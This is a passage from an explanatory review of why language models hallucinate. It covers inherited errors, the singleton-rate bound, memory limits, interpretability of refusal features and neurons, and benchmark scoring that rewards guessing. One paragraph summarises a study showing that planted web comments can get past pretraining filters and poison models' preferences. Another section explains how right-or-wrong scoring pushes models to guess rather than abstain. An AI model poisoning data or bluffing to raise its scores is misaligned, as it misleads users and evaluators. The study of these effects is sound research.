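A developer who knows about a false phrase can delete every page that contains it, but this would also delete pages that correct the error. The more widely people have corrected a falsehood, the more useful text such a filter would remove. Snoswell and colleagues point out that it would delete their own article explaining the error. It would also delete Retraction Watch's report and the publishers' corrections. For bixonimania, it would remove the withdrawal notice and the coverage that exposed the hoax.

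To keep the corrections, a filter would have to determine whether each page asserts the claim, denies it or jokes about it. Language models can make some of these judgments, but they can make the same mistakes as the model being trained. Human experts would be more reliable, but *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) notes that there are so many documents that having experts check them all would be impractical and far too expensive. Searching for a false phrase also works only if someone already knows it is wrong.

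Filtering by source can miss false claims, since peer-reviewed journals published both the nonsense phrase and the invented disease. Medical archives also contain advice that was sound when doctors wrote it but has since been superseded, so a filter would need to check a claim's date as well as its source.

The filters developers do use mainly select for format and style. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planted comments on web pages and ran the pages through the kind of filters used for Olmo 3. The filters removed most of the pages but let a small share through. Pages with ordinary comments got through at about the same rate, so the filters were not responding to the planted claims. When the team trained small models on such text, the planted opinions shifted the models' preferences, although later training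 on example answers weakened the effect, especially in the larger models.

### Whether copying is hallucination, and what to repair

Researchers who count only a model's own errors as hallucinations would exclude most of these cases, because the errors come from the training data. This distinction has some merit, since making a model more faithful to its data will make inherited errors worse.

But a librarian hands over the whole book, with its author and date, whereas a chatbot answering from training usually restates the claim in its own words, without the source or the planted joke that might have warned the reader. The bushfire models also changed the story when they repeated it.

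The right fix depends on the cause. To correct an inherited error, developers need better data or later training that contradicts the falsehood. To prevent misreading, they need to keep the context with the text, such as a label that marks a page as satire or a paper as retracted. If the chatbot found the claim by search, they need to change how it selects and reads web pages, and retraining on cleaner data may help little.

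A direct question is not enough to test whether a model's error has been corrected. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then had them play a guessing game. The model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cards. When asked to choose directly between the true and the false capital, the models preferred the false one at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, false training raised the share of picks that landed on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Later training on the truth corrected the direct answers but did not fully correct the decisions in the game.

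## Facts that appear too rarely to be learned

Even if the training data contained no falsehoods and the model misread none of it, many questions would have no answer in the data. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model which imitates its data well must get some of these questions wrong, and calculated a minimum error rate. They published the argument as a preprint in 2025 and revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

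### The premises

The result isn't obvious, because some language models never make an error. One that always answers "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that recites accurate training documents word for word. A model that matched the training distribution exactly would make none either, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. Four premises set these models aside:

- The training data contain no errors but are finite, so some facts are missing. Real data do contain errors, which should only make matters worse.
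- The model is at least roughly calibrated, as pretraining tends to make it. This rules out models that always decline or only recite.
- The facts follow no pattern, as is the case with birthdays.
- Wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Every birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

### From recognising errors to producing them

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with an easier task, which they call "Is-It-Valid". A classifier receives a text and has to decide whether it is valid. Half the test texts are valid ones, sampled from the training distribution, and half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a text if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. A model that does badly on the test must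 also produce errors when it generates text:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test texts it classifies wrongly. |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total the training distribution gives to those texts.

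The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting one adds that much to err_iiv. But the model accepts a text only if it assigns that text a probability above 1/|E|, so the same error adds at least twice as much to err.

Now suppose the model rejects valid texts that make up a share r of the training distribution. Valid texts are half the test, so this adds r/2 to err_iiv. The model gives all the texts it rejects a total probability of at least r − δ. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so at least r − δ − |V|/|E| goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

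In an invented village of 100 residents, each possible statement assigns one resident one of 365 birthdays, so 100 statements are valid and 36,400 are errors. The training data include the birthdays of 80 residents. A calibrated model gives each of those 80 statements a probability of 1% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all the possible statements about the other 20 residents. Each of these statements gets a probability just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model rejects them all, including the 20 that are true. It therefore misclassifies a fifth of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole. The table compares it with a model that only recites the 80 birthdays it has seen.

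| | Model that guesses | Model that recites |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification (err_iiv) | 10% | 10% |
| Valid texts divided by errors | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Miscalibration (δ) | 0% | 20% |
| Minimum error rate from the formula | 19.7% | none |
| Actual error rate | 19.9% | 0% |

The reciting model avoids errors by being miscalibrated. It assigns 100% of its probability to statements that make up only 80% of the training distribution, and it never generates statements about the other 20 residents.

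The inequality also applies to errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability as it would if the sentence began with "He". If the "She" and "He" sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much training data it has.

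### Counting facts that occur once

For facts without a pattern, the misclassification rate is easy to calculate. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, the trained model can't depend on it, so the date can be treated as if it were picked at random after training. Suppose the model accepts k of the 365 possible dates. It then rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts, on average, a share k/365 of the false ones. These two error rates average exactly one half. The inequality doubles this, so the minimum error rate is roughly equal to the share of questions about facts missing from the training data.

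Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. The corresponding figure for training data is the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the data. With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on N examples satisfies

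err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 stands for the two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for chance variation in which facts the training data include.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. For 10 million examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives a lower minimum of about 15% (0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0416 = 0.1529). The table shows the minimum for other amounts of data at the same singleton rate.

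| Training examples | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | none |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 15.3% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |
| unlimited | 19.5% |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. "At least 20%" is therefore a limit that the bound approaches as the numbers of examples and possible wrong answers both grow. The *Nature* version has the same constants as the preprint. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* derives the term containing N as 6 ln(300N)/√N, which the paper rounds up.

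"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the minimum. The model memorises every answer in the data. For other questions, it declines to answer as often as "I don't know" appears in the training distribution, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 10 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most 20.4%. So calibration forces a model to make errors at about the singleton rate, but no more often.

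The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. Suppose 990 examples give Einstein's birthday and ten others each give the birthday of a different obscure person. Ten of the 11 facts are singletons, but the singleton rate is only 1%. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data mention them. Someone who asks only about obscure people would get far more wrong answers than the singleton rate suggests.

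Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But models have often invented references to books and articles, even though a real publication usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that singletons don't explain this. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

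### Testing the link

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Its first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. The models were trained on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%, half the increase expected from a calibrated model. The result still fits the theory, because the models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

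If calibration causes errors, deliberately making a model less calibrated might reduce them. Miao and Kearns tried this with T5-Small, an older Google language model, which they trained further on made-up biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

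The method worked less well on GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots. Repeating examples late in its training increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. Repetition makes a model favour facts it has already learned well, so the model may bring them up too often. Still, the results suggest that deleting duplicates, as the Olmo 3 team did, can increase false statements if it removes repeated statements of the same fact.

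The assumption that facts follow no pattern suits birthdays better than chemistry, where known materials give some idea of which others might exist. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that some unseen statements, called the frontier, are more likely to be true than the rest. If a share γ of a model's frontier statements is true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false statement, which is one when γ = 1/2.

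Researchers trained two language models to propose the formulas of materials and varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. With more such examples, the models correctly predicted more materials that were later added to a public database, even when the number of different combinations stayed the same. In a test of one model on unseen materials from the same period as its training data, both correct and false proposals increased with the share of these examples. The test counted a proposal as correct only if it exactly matched a recorded material, so some of the "false" proposals may also have been possible materials. A developer who removed rare examples to prevent errors might also reduce the model's ability to find anything new.

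### When the model has seen every fact

A model may also fail to store facts that are in its training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies a model that has seen every true fact but has too little memory to store them all exactly. The model has to estimate how likely a given claim is to be on the list of facts. Every claim that isn't on the list is false, so the model never has to guess about information missing from its training data.

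Computer scientists have long studied the yes-or-no version of this task. A filter is a program that checks whether an item is on a list while using less memory than the list itself. The best-known kind, the Bloom filter of 1970, accepts everything on the list but also accepts a share ε of other items by mistake. If true facts are a tiny part of all plausible claims, such a filter needs at least

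log₂(1/ε) bits per fact

A filter that accepts 1% of all claims needs log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits per fact, because it narrows each fact down to one hundredth of the possibilities. Each extra bit per fact halves the false-positive rate, so a rate of 0.1% takes about 10 bits and a rate of one in a million takes about 20. The number of bits per fact needed to reject every false claim grows without limit as the number of possible false claims does.

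A filter can also save memory by forgetting some facts. By Guo and Li's formula, a filter with 2.3 bits per fact can accept every fact and 20% of false claims, or half the facts and only 1% of false claims. Making a model more cautious without giving it more memory moves it from the first combination towards the second, so it gives fewer false answers but also rejects more true ones.

Guo and Li prove that if training uses a logarithmic loss, like the one in pretraining, a model with limited memory does best by giving every fact the same high score instead of forgetting some. Some false claims get that score too, and the rest get zero. Medium scores for doubtful claims don't help. If the model gave a score of 40% only to false claims, that score would identify them as false, and the model could lower its loss by giving them zero instead. So any false claim with a score above zero has to share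 that score with true facts, and no cut-off can separate these false claims from the facts.

Guo and Li first tested this on small neural networks, which they trained to tell 15,145 random strings of letters (the "true" strings) from all other strings of the same length. The networks gave some false strings the same high scores as true ones. They used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When the researchers weighted mistakes on true strings more heavily in the loss, the networks recognised more true strings but also accepted far more false ones.

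The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 numbers of 13 digits each. Some runs used random numbers and others used real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Across 12 runs, the model used 14–22% more information than the minimum. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the model would wrongly accept about 100 billion 13-digit numbers, compared with 10,000 correct ones.

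These experiments tested whether models could recognise facts, not whether they wrote false ones, and it's unclear how far the memory limit affects large chatbots. The small networks stored about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold some 21 billion facts at a false-positive rate of 1%, if it stored nothing else. Guo and Li argue that much less memory is available in practice, because the same parameters are also needed for grammar and reasoning, which reduce the training loss more. If they are right, the memory limit could explain some of the invented references. A database that the model can consult would help, because the facts would no longer have to fit into the model's parameters.

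### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The results so far concern models with particular properties, such as calibration or limited memory. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims more broadly that no language model can avoid hallucination. The argument uses computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do, and counts any difference between a model's answer and the true answer as a hallucination.

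*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) sets out the basic argument using a numbered list of all possible language models and a numbered list of questions. It defines the true answer to each question as anything other than what the model with the same number answers, so every model is wrong about at least one question. A more elaborate construction makes each model wrong about infinitely many.

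The argument is valid, but it proves little about the errors people encounter. It defines the truth so that each model fails, and it doesn't estimate how often a model would be wrong about ordinary questions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain hallucinations on problems a model can solve. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from their theorem that models need outside help, such as a search tool. Search may well help for other reasons, but a model with a search tool is still a computer program, so the same argument applies to the combination.

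In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki and colleagues accept that some errors are unavoidable but argue that they can be extremely rare. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), this result requires training data of sufficient quality and quantity. That condition is not met for a birthday that appears nowhere in the data.

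Kalai and colleagues respond to claims that hallucination is inevitable by pointing out that a model can abstain. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to everything else. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" counts as a failure whenever a true answer exists, but most users wouldn't call it a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. However, their proof applies only to calibrated base models, so it doesn't cover one that only recites accurate documents.

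A program that always abstains is useless, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a program can answer without ever being wrong. For some kinds of mathematics, even a program that may abstain on statements the axioms neither prove nor disprove must also abstain on some that they do, or get some of those wrong. This limit doesn't apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition only. Like Xu and colleagues' theorem, it concerns the worst case and gives no error rate for chatbots.

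Abstention also has to be consistent. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues showing that an AI which is never wrong and handles reworded versions of a question equally well must, in effect, compute when to give up. The paper distinguishes the function that does this from the confidence cut-offs in practical systems.

Giving up calibration may not be enough to prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine the bounds that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, before the singleton theorem above. One of these bounds guarantees nothing once the number of training examples exceeds the number of unseen statements divided by the maximum number of true ones, which might suggest that enough data would end hallucination. Kalai and Vempala avoided this with an extra assumption about unseen statements, but even then the bound guarantees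 nothing if it must hold with near-certainty.

Das and Srivastava call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They prove that an innovative model will almost certainly give some probability to false statements too, provided that true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The result holds for any amount of training data and doesn't require the model to be calibrated. The guaranteed error can be tiny, though. If there are up to a million true statements, the version that holds with the greatest certainty guarantees only that about a millionth of the model's new output is false.

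The result also depends heavily on the assumption that unseen truths look no different from unseen falsehoods. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a setting where this assumption fails. An algorithm receives one example after another from an unknown formal language, which is a set of strings such as all the even numbers, and knows that the language belongs to a given collection. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that if the collection is countable, meaning that its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an algorithm can make only finitely many errors and then always produce correct strings that it has not yet received. It may need a very long time to reach that point, and it can't tell when it has. But the proof shows that a program can eventually go beyond its data without error if the truth follows a pattern it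 can learn, which birthdays don't.

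## What happens inside a language model when it fabricates

When a fact is missing from its training data, a model can still decline to answer. Researchers have measured and then changed signals inside models to trace part of what makes them decline or invent an answer. In other tests, models also gave false answers about facts they had stored.

### Finding and altering internal signals

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which holds what the model has computed about it so far. Units called neurons do part of this computation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look instead for features, which are patterns across many activations. One tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few patterns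 from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is a pattern, aⱼ is how strongly it is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccuracy and for using many patterns at once, so most of the strengths are zero for any given text. Researchers then read passages in which a pattern is active and label the pattern, for example as "basketball". The label is their interpretation and may be wrong.

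A feature that is active whenever a model invents something could be a cause of the invention or a by-product. To find out which, researchers change the feature and see whether the answer changes. They can add a multiple of the feature's pattern, dⱼ, to the activations, x, while the model is running, giving x + αdⱼ. This technique is called steering. They can also alter the model's weights so that no layer can produce the pattern.

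### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They built a substitute for the model's neurons out of 30 million features, then traced which features strengthened or weakened each other in producing an answer. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about how the model handles one prompt, which they tested by altering the same features in the original model.

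The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it was sorry but could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

In the chat, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The chat format activates this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names increase the group's activation. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

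When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model quite consistently said Batkin plays chess. Suppressing these features in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active in the Karpathy question, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the researchers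 suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" group became active and the model declined.

Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model then supplied a plausible title. Anthropic describes such errors as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That description doesn't quite fit this example, because the title was from the right field, which suggests that the model had linked Karpathy with deep learning. The intervention also doesn't show whether the model had stored the title of a paper he did write.

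The account is incomplete in other ways. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

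### Signals for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest.

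They then looked for features that were active much more often on one group than on the other. The best ones separated the two groups for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2, one feature was active for the film *12 Angry Men* and another for the non-existent "20 Angry Men".

The researchers tested whether these features affect refusals by asking the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time. Removing that feature from the weights made refusals much rarer, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

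The table shows how the same model answered a question about the birthplace of the basketball player Leo Barnhorst as the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature. The model had no correct facts about him.

| Steering strength (α) | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | born in Berlin |
| 200 | no access to such personal details |
| 400 | no information about a player of that name |
| 500 | asks whether the user means a professional soccer player |
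| 1,100 | links a "Leo Barnhart" with baseball |

Moderate steering replaced the invented birthplace with a refusal, but stronger steering produced new errors. The intervention is crude because the researchers mostly used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the overall size of the activations in those layers.

To answer a question about a player, the model first combines the parts of the player's name at the name's last token. Later attention heads, which move information between tokens, then copy facts from there to where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the player was well known, so fewer facts reached the answer, which likely explains the feature's effect.

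The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, yet the features changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training reused a mechanism that pretraining had created.

A model can register that a name is unfamiliar and still answer questions about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found a strong familiarity signal in Polish Bielik models, even at 1.5 billion parameters, but the models almost never declined a question. With the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 obscure real ones, and 7 of 42 in the known group. In the Bielik models, the signal gave obscure and invented people similar scores, so it measures familiarity rather than existence. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) points out that a refusal rule based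 on such a signal would withhold answers more often about little-known subjects. Steering a model's internal activations can turn refusals off as easily as on.

### Hallucination-associated neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for individual neurons whose activity predicts false answers. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". They then trained a simple classifier to recognise wrong answers from these measurements, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

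Across six models, classifiers could detect fabricated answers using between one and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. On new trivia questions, they were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also did well on answers about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, where their accuracy was 43%, lower than with random neurons.

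The researchers then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from zero to three. With exceptions at some settings, higher factors made models accept more false premises, such as that cats have feathers, follow misleading text more often, give up correct answers more readily when a user objected, and comply with more harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. However, none of the four tests measured false answers to ordinary factual questions.

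The researchers applied the classifiers to the base versions of the same models to find out when the neurons arise. The classifiers still predicted errors better than chance in all six models, and post-training had changed these neurons' weights relatively little in most of them. This suggests that the activity that predicts errors arises in pretraining, but it doesn't show that this activity causes the errors.

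Two follow-up studies cast doubt on the idea that a few neurons produce hallucinations. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers to detect wrong answers in six subjects, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifiers averaged 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.563 on other subjects. One trained on computer code scored 0.21 on moral questions, which means it usually rated right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

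Some of these "subjects" were also different kinds of task. Models had to judge whether financial news was positive, whether an action was wrong or whether code had a security flaw. A wrong label in these tasks isn't an invented fact. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) used only factual questions and found better transfer. A classifier trained on general trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions, and classifiers beat chance in all six transfers between the paper's three sets of questions.

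Cavus and colleagues confirmed that the neurons predict errors, but did not confirm that they are special. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 closely tracked others that the method had left out. When several neurons carry the same information, this kind of classifier tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave partly different neurons, and no neuron appeared in all three sets.

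So far, the neurons look more like a sign of false answers than a cause of them. If they caused false answers, switching them off should make a model more accurate. Vaddi and Vaddi tried this on three models and found almost no change in the rate of wrong answers. Cavus and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. They regard this as confirmation of a causal effect, but a cure for hallucination would have raised accuracy. Their scoring also counted refusals as wrong, so some of the fall could reflect more refusals rather than more false answers.

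### Wrong answers despite available knowledge

In the Karpathy example, the refusal failed and the model guessed. A model may also assign substantial probability to the right answer and still give a wrong one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured this by adding up the probabilities of every token that could begin an accepted answer:

P(correct) = Σ p(v | question), for all v in S

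A correct answer can start with different tokens if it has more than one accepted name. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, which also has other accepted names. For the first token, the model gave "Saint" a probability of 24%, "C" 13% and "St" 12%, which together make about half of the total. But the most likely single token was "Mos", at 31%, which starts a wrong answer. The software always picked the most likely token, so it chose "Mos".

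The researchers call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the correct answer's first tokens had a combined probability of at least 20%. In nine models post-trained to follow instructions, commitment failures made up 16–47% of wrong answers to short factual questions. The share rose with model size, from 16% in the smallest Qwen and Llama models to 41% and 47% in the largest.

These figures overstate how often a model had the answer. In about four-fifths of the cases, the model began with an acceptable first token and then went wrong. For example, it wrote "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model had the economist's name available. The remaining cases, in which the first token was wrong, made up 2.9–10.2% of all wrong answers.

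Even in the strict failures, the model often seems to have partial knowledge. In one Qwen model, the correct answer had an average probability of about 26% in these failures, compared with 79% in a set of correct answers. Few errors in large models occur because probability is split between different names for the same answer. Grouping tokens with the same meaning before choosing an answer corrected only about 2% of the strict failures in the two largest instruction-tuned models.

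Yeom and colleagues attribute the pattern to instruction tuning. In the strict failures of the Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with size from 31% to 57% after instruction tuning, but stayed near 30% in the base models. However, commitment failures were about as common in the largest base models, at 40–42% of wrong answers. Instruction tuning seems to increase the models' confidence in these errors without making them a much larger share of all wrong answers. The result is also limited to short answers, because the paper's figures for full sentences conflict. The main text reports an average probability of 77% on the correct answer when the model was wrong, while an appendix reports almost none.

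In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that models fail to use stored facts. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appears and asked it to supply the missing name, date or place. They then asked four questions about the fact without the article, two of them in reverse. A model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

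By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but for 25–33% of the facts they could not reliably answer all four questions without step-by-step reasoning. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. In the leading models, less popular facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled.

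The test is strict because a fact counts as not recalled if the model fails one reversed question. It also makes facts more likely to count as stored, because Wikipedia is a common source of training data and the preceding text offers clues. The 95–98% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has stored a birthday that appears on one obscure page.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a similar problem when models had to choose between two scientists. Separate questions checked whether the model had the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist and the fact that matched the right one. With one Claude setting, the model answered both questions correctly in 60.66% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist, so it had the relevant facts but did not combine them correctly. Failure on both questions accounted for at most 5.5% of errors.

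The wording of a prompt can also cause such errors. *HACK* (2025) induced wrong answers to questions that models could otherwise answer, using prompts such as a story about two students preparing for a test in which a guess might earn partial credit. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls errors of this kind "semantic illusions", after the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. The paper reserves "confabulation" for answers that stay wrong under any change short of retraining the model. This is hard to establish, because an untried prompt might still produce the right answer.

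So a model can fabricate an answer even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. This is consistent with the singleton theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. Declining to answer is the right remedy when the question is about a birthday that no document mentions, but declining the Boardwalk question could withhold an answer that the model would have reached by reasoning first.

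## Why training and tests reward guessing

Most tests score answers as either right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. Developers often score answers the same way during reinforcement learning, which can affect how often a model guesses.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

When a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, an answer's average score equals its probability of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers. The list of plausible answers is finite and includes at least one right answer, so their probabilities of being right add up to at least 100%. At least one answer must therefore have a probability above zero, and giving it earns more on average than abstaining.

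If a birthday is missing from the training data, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that guesses gets about 27 right and 9,973 wrong. A model that always declines to answer makes no errors but ranks lower on a test that counts only correct answers.

A tester can discourage guessing by subtracting L points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

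p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or three points per error. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence required (t) | Penalty (L) | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
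| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Giving t points for "I don't know" and zero for an error creates the same incentive. With t = 0.75, the scores for a right answer, an abstention and an error are 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each and dividing by 0.25 turns them into 1, 0 and −3.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, because how confident a model should be before answering depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but one about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. The model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't given.

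### How popular tests score uncertainty

To find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several tests, while SWE-bench consists of programming problems and Humanity's Last Exam of very hard academic questions. Of the ten tests involved, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Its graders rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user should get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations should get a 5 or 6, so guessing may score higher than admitting uncertainty even on WildBench.

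Humanity's Last Exam also reports how far models' stated confidence differs from their accuracy. But a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would get a perfect score on that measure.

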